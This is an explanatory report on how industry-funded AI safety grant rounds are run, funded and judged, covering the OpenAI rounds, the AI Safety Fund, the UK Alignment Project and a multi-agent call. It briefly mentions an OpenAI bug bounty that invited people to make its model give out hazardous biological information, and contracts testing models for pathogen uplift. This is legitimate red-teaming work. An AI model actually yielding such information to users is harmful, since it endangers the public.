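# Industry-funded grant rounds for AI safety research: how they are run, who is funded and what they add

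## What an industry-funded grant round is

An industry-funded grant round is a competition for research grants funded partly or wholly by AI developers or large technology companies. It starts with a call for proposals and ends with the awards. In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, these rounds fund people in universities, nonprofits and small independent groups. Much of the work is on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended, especially as they grow more capable.

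In a grant round, the funder supplies the money. An open call, or request for proposals (RFP), is the public invitation to submit proposals. The administrator runs the call and pays the grants; it may be the funder itself, or a charity or government institute acting for it. A pooled fund combines money from several funders and awards it through a single process.

A recent OpenAI call shows how a grant usually runs. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September 2026, offered $5 million for outside research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. Applicants submit a summary of under a page, a proposal of at most three pages, a timeline, a budget and a disclosure of their financial ties to industry. If the study involves minors, they also explain how they will obtain consent and what they will do when a participant discloses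 harm. Applications closed on 6 October. A panel of internal experts and advisers judges them against published criteria, including rigour, feasibility and fit with OpenAI's internal research agenda, and OpenAI has promised to notify winners by 13 November. Winners must accept a grant agreement on OpenAI's terms before they receive any money. A single grant can reach $1 million, of which no more than 10% may go to indirect costs (the university's or institute's overheads). Winners must send OpenAI an update in the first quarter of 2027 and a final report on methods, results and limitations. OpenAI encourages them to publish but does not require it.

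Applicants to some larger rounds submit a short expression of interest (EOI) before the full proposal, so most of those rejected have written only a page or two.

### Grants and the other ways companies pay

A payment is a grant if the recipient designed the project. The funder names a field and picks among the proposals. The researcher chooses the question and method, must report what happened, and is free to reach conclusions the funder doesn't like.

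In a contract for model testing, the company decides what it wants to know, such as whether an unreleased model would help someone make a pathogen, and hires a firm or institute to find out. The tester reports its findings to the company, and the contract specifies who owns them and whether anyone else may read them.

A fellowship supports a person for a fixed time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), OpenAI's safety fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from the company's staff between September 2026 and February 2027. Each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows receive credits for OpenAI's API, the interface through which customers use its models, but no access to its internal systems. A single call for applications can offer both grants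 and fellowships. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply instead for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

A bug bounty pays people for finding flaws. OpenAI ran one from April to June 2026, according to its notice on Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. OpenAI set a challenge of five questions and decided in advance what would count as success. It invited people with experience in biosecurity or in attacking AI models to try to make its GPT-5.5 model give out hazardous biological information.

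The recipient of a gift doesn't promise to do any particular work. Companies make gifts to university departments and charities, but call some of them grants, which can be misleading. The Hill reported in *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* that the recipients could spend the money however they chose, although OpenAI had asked them to apply with projects on topics such as AI literacy.

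Finally, a company can give access to its models or computers instead of cash. Some firms give this access case by case, while others award it through a competition, which makes it a grant round. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in compute credits on Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models, to people who study the safety of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some awards combine cash and credits. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI promised 14 policy projects a total of $1 million in cash and up to another $1 million in API credits.

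The differences determine who chooses the research question and who controls the results. Suppose a psychologist suspects that heavy chatbot use makes some teenagers lonelier. Under a contract, she can study this only if the company wants it studied, and the company may keep the results. With a gift to her department, she could go ahead without asking anyone. Under a grant, she proposes the study, and if the funder's panel picks her proposal over the others, she can carry it out and publish what she finds. A grant funder therefore has most of its influence before the research begins, when it lists the topics and chooses the winners. In OpenAI's teen call, for example, the company may prefer research that involves ChatGPT, and applicants must show how their work relates to the programme's goals.

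The teen call has no rule on who owns the data or code that a project produces. Any such rule would have to be in the grant agreement, which the researcher sees later than the call. Judging how independent a grant is therefore requires reading both the agreement and the announcement.

### Why companies pay and why researchers apply

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why the company gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a pooled fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. OpenAI argues that companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, are well placed to do research that needs those models and a great deal of computing power, but have no such advantage in conceptual and theoretical work. It also argues that today's dominant methods may fail to scale, which would leave the field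 with few alternatives if everyone had worked along the same lines as the big laboratories. Funding outside research is a hedge against that risk, and is most useful when the outsiders think differently from the company. Some of the fund's researchers do come from other disciplines. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first awards include one to economists at Yale and MIT who will apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems.

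A second reason to run a grant round is to increase the number of people working on AI safety. OpenAI wrote in its Superalignment call that it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field", and it did not require prior experience in alignment. A larger field also gives a company more people to hire, though the call does not give this as a reason.

A third reason is credibility. If a company studies how its own product affects children, people will be suspicious of the results whatever they are. OpenAI's call for proposals on teens therefore seeks evidence that can help answer questions facing policymakers and regulators, and one of its criteria is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products". OpenAI gave a related reason for its policy grants: technology companies should not decide alone how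 AI's benefits are shared.

Companies also fund work on tools and problems that no single company is responsible for. A good test for dangerous capabilities is useful to every developer, including the rivals of whoever paid for it, so developers have a reason to share the cost. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. Its purposes include standardised third-party evaluations of frontier models. The same reasoning applies to the call for up to $10 million described in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which the company launched with Schmidt Sciences and other partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* explains that the risks arise when agents from many different makers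 interact.

Researchers have simpler motives. They mostly need money for salaries, both their own and those of students and postdocs, which grants can pay and credits cannot. They also need computing power, which has become a larger part of the work as models have grown. Access to the models themselves is harder to buy. OpenAI concedes that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models, yet its safety fellows, as noted, get only the interface that customers use, with no internal access. A grant may therefore relieve a shortage of money or computing time without improving access to the models.

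### The 2015 round and its successors

The format came to AI safety through a donation from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Musk responded by donating $10 million. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced the donation on 22 January, and the institute released its call for proposals the same day, according to *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016).

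The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) announced about $6 million in funding. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would go to small teams, and centre grants of up to about $1.5 million would go to new centres for AI policy. Research that only made AI more capable was ineligible. Applicants for project grants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words. The institute's panel invited the better applicants to submit proposals of up to 15 pages, which outside experts reviewed in confidence and a panel of scientists ranked. The process took a little over five months from the call for proposals to the selection of winners. The institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) explained that the money went to each researcher's institution and that renewal from year to year depended on a progress report.

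Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported nearly 300 applicants and 37 winning teams, about one in eight. Three projects tried to have AI systems learn what people want by observing them. Others studied machines that explain their decisions and the economic effects of AI. The awards varied a good deal in size. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports $136,000 for a study of human control over AI weapons and $1.5 million for a policy centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported $49,310 for her forecasting project. With another $8,700 from a different institute, this paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016 and left a little for workshops and the website.

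Musk donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute's programme, but the institute held back $4 million for later work, so he contributed at most $6 million to this round. The Oxford Martin School's piece wrongly has the whole $10 million going to the 37 projects. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 because it thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. That brings the total to just under $7.2 million, which agrees with the "about $7 million" that Kumar gave as the plan. The institute's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the amount awarded as $6.5 million and does not explain the difference. Yearly renewals may be the cause, since the institute had warned grantees that its committee would probably cut some grants and end others.

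Open Philanthropy's money also changed which projects won grants. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line before Open Philanthropy contributed. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second stage; ten did, and four of those won grants.

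By the time of that update, the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the round. Open Philanthropy was pleased with much of the work but noticed two weaknesses. Many projects ran for three years on around $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected a single graduate student to cost. It had also grown more worried about researchers who put a safety label on work they would have done anyway. The institute's rules for applicants had already warned against "fishing for money" and said that such proposals would not be funded.

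Whether the 2015 round was industry-funded is a matter of definition. Musk gave as an individual, and no AI company ran the call. The institute even told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for corporate research budgets. Companies have since put their own money into outside safety work, in rounds that include:

- October 2023: the AI Safety Fund, which announced its first grants in April 2024 and a further group in December 2025 (Frontier Model Forum dates).
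- December 2023: OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants.
- July 2025: the Alignment Project, with its first 60 awards in February 2026.
- May 2026: OpenAI's Industrial Policy Grants, only partly about safety.
- June 2026: the multi-agent safety call from Google DeepMind and its partners.
- August 2026: Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker credits for safety research.
- September 2026: OpenAI's grants for research on AI and teenagers.

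## Who holds the money and who decides

Companies fund outside researchers in four ways. They can run a round themselves, pool money with other firms under an administrator, add money to a government fund, or issue a joint call for proposals with charities and public agencies. Some companies do several of these at once. OpenAI has run its own rounds, contributed to the AI Safety Fund and paid into the UK government's Alignment Project.

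Every grant programme has someone who writes the call for applications, someone who scores them and someone who pays. Someone may also have the power to block a grant that the scorers favoured. Different people or organisations can hold these roles. A company can fund a programme without choosing who receives the money, or choose the recipients when another donor provides most of the funding.

### Rounds that a company runs itself

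The most direct arrangement is for a company to administer its own grants, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment Fast Grants, launched in December 2023. OpenAI wrote the call, took in the applications and promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline. It credited 18 people with the announcement, including its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and named no outside reviewers in it.

It is harder to establish who paid. OpenAI described a $10 million programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt" but did not say how much of the money was his. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the programme at OpenAI, thanked Schmidt for his support on the day it opened but gave no figure either. Schmidt may have paid half or more, so counting the full $10 million as company money would overstate OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI also did not explain whether Schmidt had any say over the winners, but as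 far as the public record shows, the company controlled the whole programme.

OpenAI controlled the subject matter of its 2026 policy grants even more closely. That April it published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals for how governments should respond to advanced AI, and promised to support people who would test and challenge them. It issued the call for applications in May. According to OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), applicants had to name the specific proposals in the company's document that their project would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". They applied through OpenAI's portal, and the company declined to discuss proposals with them individually.

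More than 400 people and organisations responded, and in August OpenAI announced 14 winning projects without describing a selection panel. It published the results under the heading of Global Affairs, its policy department. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, quoted Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, on the reasons for the grants. OpenAI's policy staff seem to have led the programme, though the company has not said who scored the applications. Chalfant also noted that the American winners come from across the political spectrum, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute to the Progressive Policy Institute. This range gives some protection against a party-political slant but less against a slant towards OpenAI, because OpenAI picked all the winners and think tanks that disagree about taxes may agree about AI companies.

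Up to half the value of the policy grants is in credits for OpenAI's own models. Thinking Machines Lab's August 2026 safety grants consist entirely of credits for its Tinker service, so the company hands out no money. It had recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and it listed promising research directions on the safety of such models and invited people with other ideas to get in touch. The credits use computing capacity that is probably worth less to the company than their face value. The company also keeps some practical control over the work, because the experiments run on its service and would stop if it closed the account.

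A company that runs its own grant round can reject a proposal at any stage without explaining why, so it doesn't need a veto. Outside reviewers would limit this power only if the company bound itself to follow their advice. OpenAI has not said whether its panel's decisions are final in its call for proposals on AI and teenagers.

The arrangement still has some advantages. The company can move quickly, and its own researchers may be the best judges of a technical proposal. Responsibility is also clear, because the company alone is to blame if it turns down every project that might embarrass it.

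### Companies pool their money

The AI Safety Fund was meant to put some distance between the companies and the researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded earlier that year, created the fund in October 2023. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists four philanthropic donors alongside the companies: Eric Schmidt, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the McGovern and Packard foundations. The Forum did not break the fund's total down by funder, so the companies' share is unclear, as it is in the Fast Grants.

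The companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House that year, including one to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. The Forum described the fund as an important part of fulfilling that commitment. A fund run by the companies themselves would have been a weak way to fulfill it, because they would have chosen the researchers who tested their products.

The Forum gave the job of running the fund to the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, which did so under the name Meridian Prime. The companies paid into the fund, and Meridian issued the calls for proposals and awarded the grants to the researchers' institutions. An advisory committee supported Meridian. Its members were to include independent experts, people with experience of grantmaking and experts from AI companies.

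The separation was therefore never complete. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian Institute promised to work in partnership with the Forum and draw on its member companies' technical and operational expertise. This was reasonable because few people outside the companies knew much about testing their models. But neither organisation said where advice ended and selection began, or whether an expert from one company could comment on a proposal to test that company's model.

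According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund's first grants went to "solicited grantees", researchers whom the fund had approached, rather than to applicants from an open call. The most important decision in a solicited round is whom to ask, and the Forum did not say who made it. The Forum gave the advisory committee a different job, guiding further opportunities to share the funded research.

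Open calls with firmer rules followed in November and December 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity said that the fund "is independent of its funders" and that critical views of them would not disqualify a proposal. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy, read a template of the grant agreement and confirm that they could sign it. The fund made the same promise about critics in its biosecurity call and, a month later, in its call for research on AI agents.

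This promise went further than anything in OpenAI's or Thinking Machines Lab's announcements. Under Meridian's rules, if a university team had publicly accused Microsoft of carelessness and then proposed to measure how well Microsoft's models help hackers, the accusation could not count against its application. But the promise covered only applicants' views, and did not prevent the funders from influencing the choice of topics through the advisory committee.

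#### What changed in June 2025

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it would close, and the Forum took over the fund. The AI Safety Fund explained the choice in a notice that survives in a copy of its website, praising the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to steer research money towards new safety priorities as they arise. Under the old arrangement, the selling point had been Meridian's distance from those developers.

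The Frontier Model Forum has also changed how it describes the fund. While Meridian Prime was in charge, the Forum said that Meridian administered the fund independently. The Forum now says it manages the fund directly. It still calls the research independent, but not the administration, and it doesn't repeat the promise about critics. That promise appeared in calls for proposals, so the Forum may not have dropped it and may include it in the next call.

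It is less clear whether the change affected any grants. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. They had applied to calls that Meridian issued in late 2024 with January 2025 deadlines, so Meridian had the proposals for about five months before it announced its closure. The Forum described the review as rigorous but did not say whether Meridian's evaluators had finished it or who approved the final list.

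The Forum has more obvious control over the remaining money, which it plans to spend on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. The Forum, an association whose members build the models, now decides which bottlenecks are urgent. It will also decide how to spend the foundations' money, since the philanthropic contributions went into the same fund.

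The takeover looks more like a practical solution than a plan by the companies to gain control. Meridian was closing, grants were pending, and the Forum knew the fund well. But another outside administrator could have preserved the separation. OpenAI used one a few months later, when it gave money to the Alignment Project and Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helped administer the grant. Neither the Forum nor the fund explained why they had not done something similar.

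A pooled fund still has an advantage over a company's own round, whoever runs the fund, because four rivals share it and each has a reason to object if another tries to steer money towards research that flatters it. Their rivalry gives no protection where their interests coincide. For example, none of the four gains from research that supports expensive new duties for all of them.

### Companies add money to a government's fund

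The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) designed and leads the Alignment Project, and the companies joined as members of a coalition. The project opened in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when UK AISI announced the first 60 awards and a new funding total of £27 million.

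UK AISI wrote the call and the list of research priorities. It also recruited expert advisers, most of them academics, to "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. One, Sydney Levine, was listed with a visiting post at Google DeepMind, which does not back the fund. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants, which is a potential conflict of interest unrelated to company money. UK AISI told applicants that it would take conflicts into account from the first stage of review, and its rules give the advisers no part in scoring. It has not published how it handled LawZero's application.

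People chosen by the government have the leading role in scoring. Research Sponsors, the institute's advisers to shortlisted applicants, judge the short first applications. A separate panel assesses the full proposals and makes recommendations, and a selection board decides. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows all funders in the coalition to review the applications themselves and score them "according to their own criteria". UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025) repeats the rule. Anthropic and AWS were in the coalition before the first application arrived, so both had this right from the start.

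The rule's effect on a company's power depends on how its score is used. If each funder scores projects only to decide where its own money goes, a company can favour projects it likes but has no influence over the rest of the fund. If the company's scores go to the selection board along with the panel's, it can also influence how the government spends public money. The guidance would allow either, since it states only that final decisions follow from the review or reviews.

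Other details support the first reading. Although the coalition presents itself as one fund, some contributions carry their own restrictions. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research institute through which the Canadian AI Safety Institute contributes, described a contribution of up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research. AWS's part includes up to £5 million in cloud credits. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that only certain funders accept applications from companies, and that these applicants may receive venture capital in exchange for shares. It also recommends that projects funded directly by UK AISI last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the programme in general.

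In the same document, UK AISI narrowed the scoring rule slightly by writing that "certain funders", which it did not name, might apply additional scoring methods. This suggests that it expected some funders to do so and others to leave scoring to the panel.

#### OpenAI's assurance

OpenAI's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) is roughly a fifth of the £27 million and nearly half of the new money announced in February. OpenAI said its money would neither set up a separate programme or selection process "nor influence the existing process". It said the money would let the fund support more "already-vetted, high-quality projects" in the current round.

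The rule allows every funder to score applications but does not require it, so it is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it did not score any. The dates also support OpenAI's claim. First applications closed on 10 September 2025, shortlisted applicants had until 15 October to submit full proposals, and UK AISI planned to tell them its decisions by 19 November. The public announcement that OpenAI had joined came about three months later. By then the institute had fixed the topics and completed much or all of the review. OpenAI would have found it difficult to influence the choice of topics, and there is no evidence that it influenced the scores.

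Late money can still change which projects are funded, even if it doesn't change their scores. At the average of about £450,000 per project, OpenAI's contribution would pay for 12 of the 60, though this is a rough estimate because some of the £27 million may be credits. In 2015, Open Philanthropy's late contribution to the Future of Life Institute's round paid for projects below the original funding line. If a fund works down a ranked list, extra money goes to the next projects regardless of the donor's preferences, which matter a good deal more if the donor can choose among the vetted projects. OpenAI's announcement implies the first method but doesn't rule out the second, and it doesn't identify which projects the company's money supports.

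The assurance also covers only OpenAI and only this round. It does not cover Anthropic or AWS, which belonged to the coalition throughout the review. If OpenAI took part in another round from the beginning under the same rules, it would have the right to score, though UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

It is not known whether any funder used its right to score. In its account of the round, UK AISI mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board, presumably the selection board, but no scoring by funders. Funders may not have scored at all, or a few may have scored privately to decide which projects to pay for. The institute could settle this by publishing which funders submitted scores, whether the board saw those scores, and who paid for which project.

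#### Vetoes and terms

No coalition member has an explicit veto over a project that the others want to fund. The closest thing is the right of UK AISI and its partners to remove an application if the information supplied does not satisfy their due diligence requirements. These checks test whether the applicant is sound and eligible, so a company that used them to block an unwelcome study would be stretching the rule. A funder that dislikes a project can probably withhold its own money while the others go ahead, whereas in a round with one funder, the same dislike would end the project.

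A funder may also have a say after the award. The funding agreement is between the funder or funders and the researcher's institution. The British government uses a standard agreement that it does not negotiate, while other funders may set different terms. When applicants asked whether they would need permission to publish, UK AISI said this would depend on the project and the source of the money, and advised them to check with the funder before releasing results. It added that projects backed by venture capital might face extra limits on commercial or sensitive information.

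Government leadership is still a real check, because UK AISI chose the questions, appointed the people who judged the answers, and would have had a fund without OpenAI. But it depends on OpenAI and Microsoft more than it did at the launch. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* quotes David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, calling the two companies' support "invaluable". A government that wants such money again has a reason to keep its donors content, even if they never ask for anything.

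### Joint calls

Google DeepMind issued the multi-agent safety call of June 2026 jointly with three partners: Schmidt Sciences (Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation), the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity) and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the call. The Alignment Project, by contrast, began as one organisation's programme that others later joined.

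Schmidt Sciences answers applicants' questions and, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, manages the joint call on the partners' behalf. The philanthropy is therefore an intermediary between the company and the applicants, much as Meridian was in the AI Safety Fund. Unlike Meridian, Schmidt Sciences is also a partner in the call and helped to launch it.

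The partners openly named three papers that inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA (a government agency) and the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity). Google DeepMind's paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, considers what happens if very capable AI emerges from networks of specialised agents rather than from a single system. The company therefore helped to decide what the call was about, but the other two organisations each had comparable influence. The foundation traces the subject through earlier work back to Marvin Minsky in 1986, so Google DeepMind is very unlikely to have invented it to serve its own interests.

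Much less is public about how proposals will be judged. When it launched the call, the Cooperative AI Foundation did not say who would score the proposals, whether every partner had to approve a grant, or how much each would contribute. If Schmidt Sciences appoints independent reviewers and the partners accept their ranking, Google DeepMind influences only the topics. But if each partner sits on the final committee and has a veto, the company, the charity and the agency can each block a project. The partners expect to announce the awards in autumn 2026 and could name the reviewers then.

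Google is both a partner, through its AI laboratory, and a supporter, through its charity. No rival AI developer is a partner, so only the public and philanthropic partners can object if the selection favours Google's interests. Their independence therefore matters more than it would in a fund with four competing companies.

Schmidt's money has gone into all four arrangements. He backed OpenAI's Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund, and Schmidt Sciences supports the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call. This makes the funders less diverse than a list of their names suggests. A researcher who failed to persuade Schmidt's organisation in one programme might find it funding the next, although it has no known role in choosing winners in most of them.

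### The arrangements compared

The table runs from the most company control to the least, though the order of the last two is a matter of judgement. The Alignment Project gives companies a written right to score, which the multi-agent call is not known to do. But a company helped frame the multi-agent call from the beginning, while UK AISI set the Alignment Project's questions and appointed its panel.

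| Arrangement | Who writes the call | Who scores | Who can stop a grant | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own round (OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab) | The company | The company, as far as is known; advisers join OpenAI's panel for the teen call | The company | The company, often in credits; Schmidt paid an undisclosed part of the Fast Grants |
| Pooled fund (AI Safety Fund) | Meridian until June 2025; now the Forum | Meridian's evaluators under the old system; unpublished under the Forum | The Forum, as manager | Four AI companies and several philanthropies; shares unpublished |
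| Joint call (multi-agent safety) | The partners together, including Google DeepMind | Unpublished; Schmidt Sciences runs operations | Unpublished | The partners and Google.org; shares unpublished |
| Government's fund (Alignment Project) | UK AISI | An independent panel; each funder may add its own scores | The selection board; a funder can probably withhold its own money | Governments, philanthropies and companies, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI |

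## From call to payment: how applications are made and judged

UK AISI has published the Alignment Project's application form, criteria, cost rules and standard contract, so readers can follow an application through the fund's first round from the call to the first payment. Much less is public about the rounds companies run themselves.

### The first 1,200 words

Under UK AISI's guidance, applicants began with an eligibility statement. They confirmed that the host organisation was an academic institution, a nonprofit or a suitable company, and promised to supply whatever the funders needed for background checks. The lead applicant had to hold an employment contract with the host for the length of the grant, so most PhD students couldn't lead a project, though they could work on one. Independent researchers could apply, and UK AISI would usually pair them with an organisation to receive the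 money.

The expression of interest (EOI) followed in the same online form. Applicants had up to 500 words for the problem and how to solve it, 500 for deliverables and timing, and 200 for the budget. They also listed their five most relevant pieces of earlier work and chose the research priority closest to their project. The budget could be a rough estimate, and university researchers could submit the form before their finance offices had approved anything.

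Reviewers judged each EOI against five criteria:

- Relevant: the project fits the fund's aims and defines its problem clearly.
- Feasible: the plan has clear objectives and methods, and a realistic budget and timetable.
- Innovative: the work goes beyond small improvements to what exists.
- Actionable: the project will produce something tangible, with a route by which other people will come to use it.
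- Able to deliver: the team has the expertise and track record for the work, and asks for a reasonable sum.

An application had to pass all five criteria. UK AISI published no weights or pass marks, and when applicants asked which criterion mattered most, it replied that it assessed EOIs "holistically". If more projects passed than the fund could take forward, the reviewers probably also had to rank them.

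Some of the criteria are hard to reconcile with the fund's other aims. The call welcomed people who were only beginning to explore alignment, but the last criterion favours applicants with a track record. UK AISI also warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. To show that a project was actionable, applicants had to consider how it met the needs of industry or regulators. A mathematician with a theorem about the limits of human oversight might struggle to show this, although UK AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment.

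The reviewers had very little time. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and UK AISI planned to send out the results a week later. There were more than 800 EOIs, each up to 1,200 words long. At 20 minutes per EOI, reading them all once would take about 267 hours, or a full week for about seven people, and a second reading would double that. UK AISI has not published how many people read each EOI or whether it met its date. UK AISI's *Grants* gives two to four weeks for the first review in its earlier Challenge Fund, a smaller government programme with the same two stages.

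Applicants who failed at this stage received no individual feedback.

### Four weeks with a Research Sponsor

Each shortlisted applicant had four weeks to work with a Research Sponsor, whom UK AISI assigned based on the proposal's subject. The sponsor could question the scope and methods, point out risks, help fit the budget to the work and check the final version. The full application consisted of an updated EOI, a project plan and detailed costs.

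The sponsor then had to leave the decision to the separate panel and could not tell the applicant the result. UK AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", since an adviser who has spent a month improving a proposal will want it to win.

The separation has limits, because the sponsors who help improve the proposals also helped choose the shortlist by reviewing the EOIs, and they usually hold monthly calls with the winning teams. Their advice is useful to newcomers. An economist who has never written for an alignment panel, for example, can learn what it expects before it judges her proposal. But applicants also have good reason to accept their sponsors' suggestions, so proposals may drift towards what the institute's own researchers already believe. Some sponsors will also have had more time to help than others, and the panel had no obvious way to correct for this.

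### Three months late, or three months quiet

UK AISI aimed to make its last decisions by 19 November, 16 weeks after the call opened. The government announced the first 60 awards on 20 February 2026, three months after that target, according to the copy of its notice on Granted AI.

Some winners may have heard long before the announcement, which ministers made as the AI Impact Summit in India was ending. The government may have saved it for the occasion. But OpenAI meant its late contribution to pay for extra projects in the same round, so some awards were probably still open after November.

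Even the original timetable left little time to hire. At a webinar in August 2025, one applicant pointed out that a start two weeks after the decision allowed no time to recruit researchers, and that any delay would leave less time for an already short project. UK AISI answered that teams could include recruitment in their plans and that it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone.

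UK AISI had also told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for later rounds. In February it promised to open the next round in the summer, and its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. That round now looks unlikely, as noted, though UK AISI expects to run other academic grants. Applicants who narrowly missed the shortlist in September 2025 therefore have no comments on their proposals and no new round to enter.

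### The odds

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 (about 13%) to write full proposals and funded 60 of those (about 59%), so fewer than 8% of all applications succeeded.

Those odds were probably worse before the new donors arrived. At the eventual average grant, the original £15 million would have funded 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist, instead of 60. Grants might have been smaller if the fund had been smaller, but the calculation suggests that the later donations nearly doubled the success rate at the second stage.

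| Round | Applications | Awards | Success rate | From call to public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Nearly 300 | 37 | About 12% | Just over 5 months |
| AI Safety Fund, calls of late 2024 | More than 100 | 11 | Under 11% | About a year |
| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | More than 800 | 60 | Under 8% | Nearly 7 months |
| OpenAI policy grants, 2026 | More than 400 | 14 | Under 4% | About 3 months |

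These rates measure competition for the money and are a poor guide to the quality of the winners. A broad call attracts more hopeless applications than a narrow one, which lowers its success rate and makes it look more selective. The AI Safety Fund's calls were narrow. Its *AISF AI Agent Evals RFP*, for example, covered ways to verify the identity of AI agents and evaluate their safety, so people without a background in security or testing would have had little to propose.

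The AI Safety Fund was also the slowest of the four. Its cybersecurity call closed on 20 January 2025 and allowed projects of up to a year, according to the grant-listing site fundsforNGOs. The Frontier Model Forum named the winners in December, after a gap almost as long as the longest project allowed. The winners already had their money by then, so the real wait was shorter, but it is not known by how much. The change of administrator in June may have contributed to the delay. Delay is a particular problem for this fund because it supports only research on deployed models, as the Frontier Model Forum explained at its first round. A team that proposed in January to test the best model on the market would have had to change its plans by the end of the year.

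OpenAI designed its Superalignment Fast Grants for speed, with a simple application and a promised answer within four weeks. UK AISI allowed about four weeks just for sponsors and applicants to revise their drafts. Four weeks is enough to find the obviously good proposals but leaves little time to improve a promising one, so a fast round probably favours people who already know how to write for the funder. OpenAI's promise is only a target, and it doesn't show how well the panel chose.

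The 2026 multi-agent safety call has two tiers, divided by budget. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes one tier of up to $300,000 for pilot studies and focused investigations, and another of $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative work. Researchers can apply to both. The call doesn't mention a short first stage, so all applicants appear to write a full proposal, even for the smallest grants.

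Its criteria resemble the Alignment Project's, with one useful addition that the partners call "philanthropic fit". Applicants must show that some failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. The Challenge Fund similarly seeks research that would not happen without its money. The Alignment Project's five criteria include no such test, so a proposal could meet all of them even if an AI company was about to do the same work.

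### The contract and the money

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which UK AISI is part of, has published its standard agreement for the Alignment Project grants it funds. Under it, recipients do the work and pay for it, then claim the money back each month. Each claim is due by the tenth working day of the following month, and the department pays within 30 days of approving it.

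The host therefore needs savings. If a project spends £450,000 evenly over a year, it spends £37,500 a month. The host pays for January, claims in mid-February and, if the department approves the claim at once, has its money by the middle of March. By then it has spent about £94,000. A university can cover that easily, but a nonprofit with three employees may have to turn the grant down. UK AISI will consider one advance payment, but only in exceptional circumstances.

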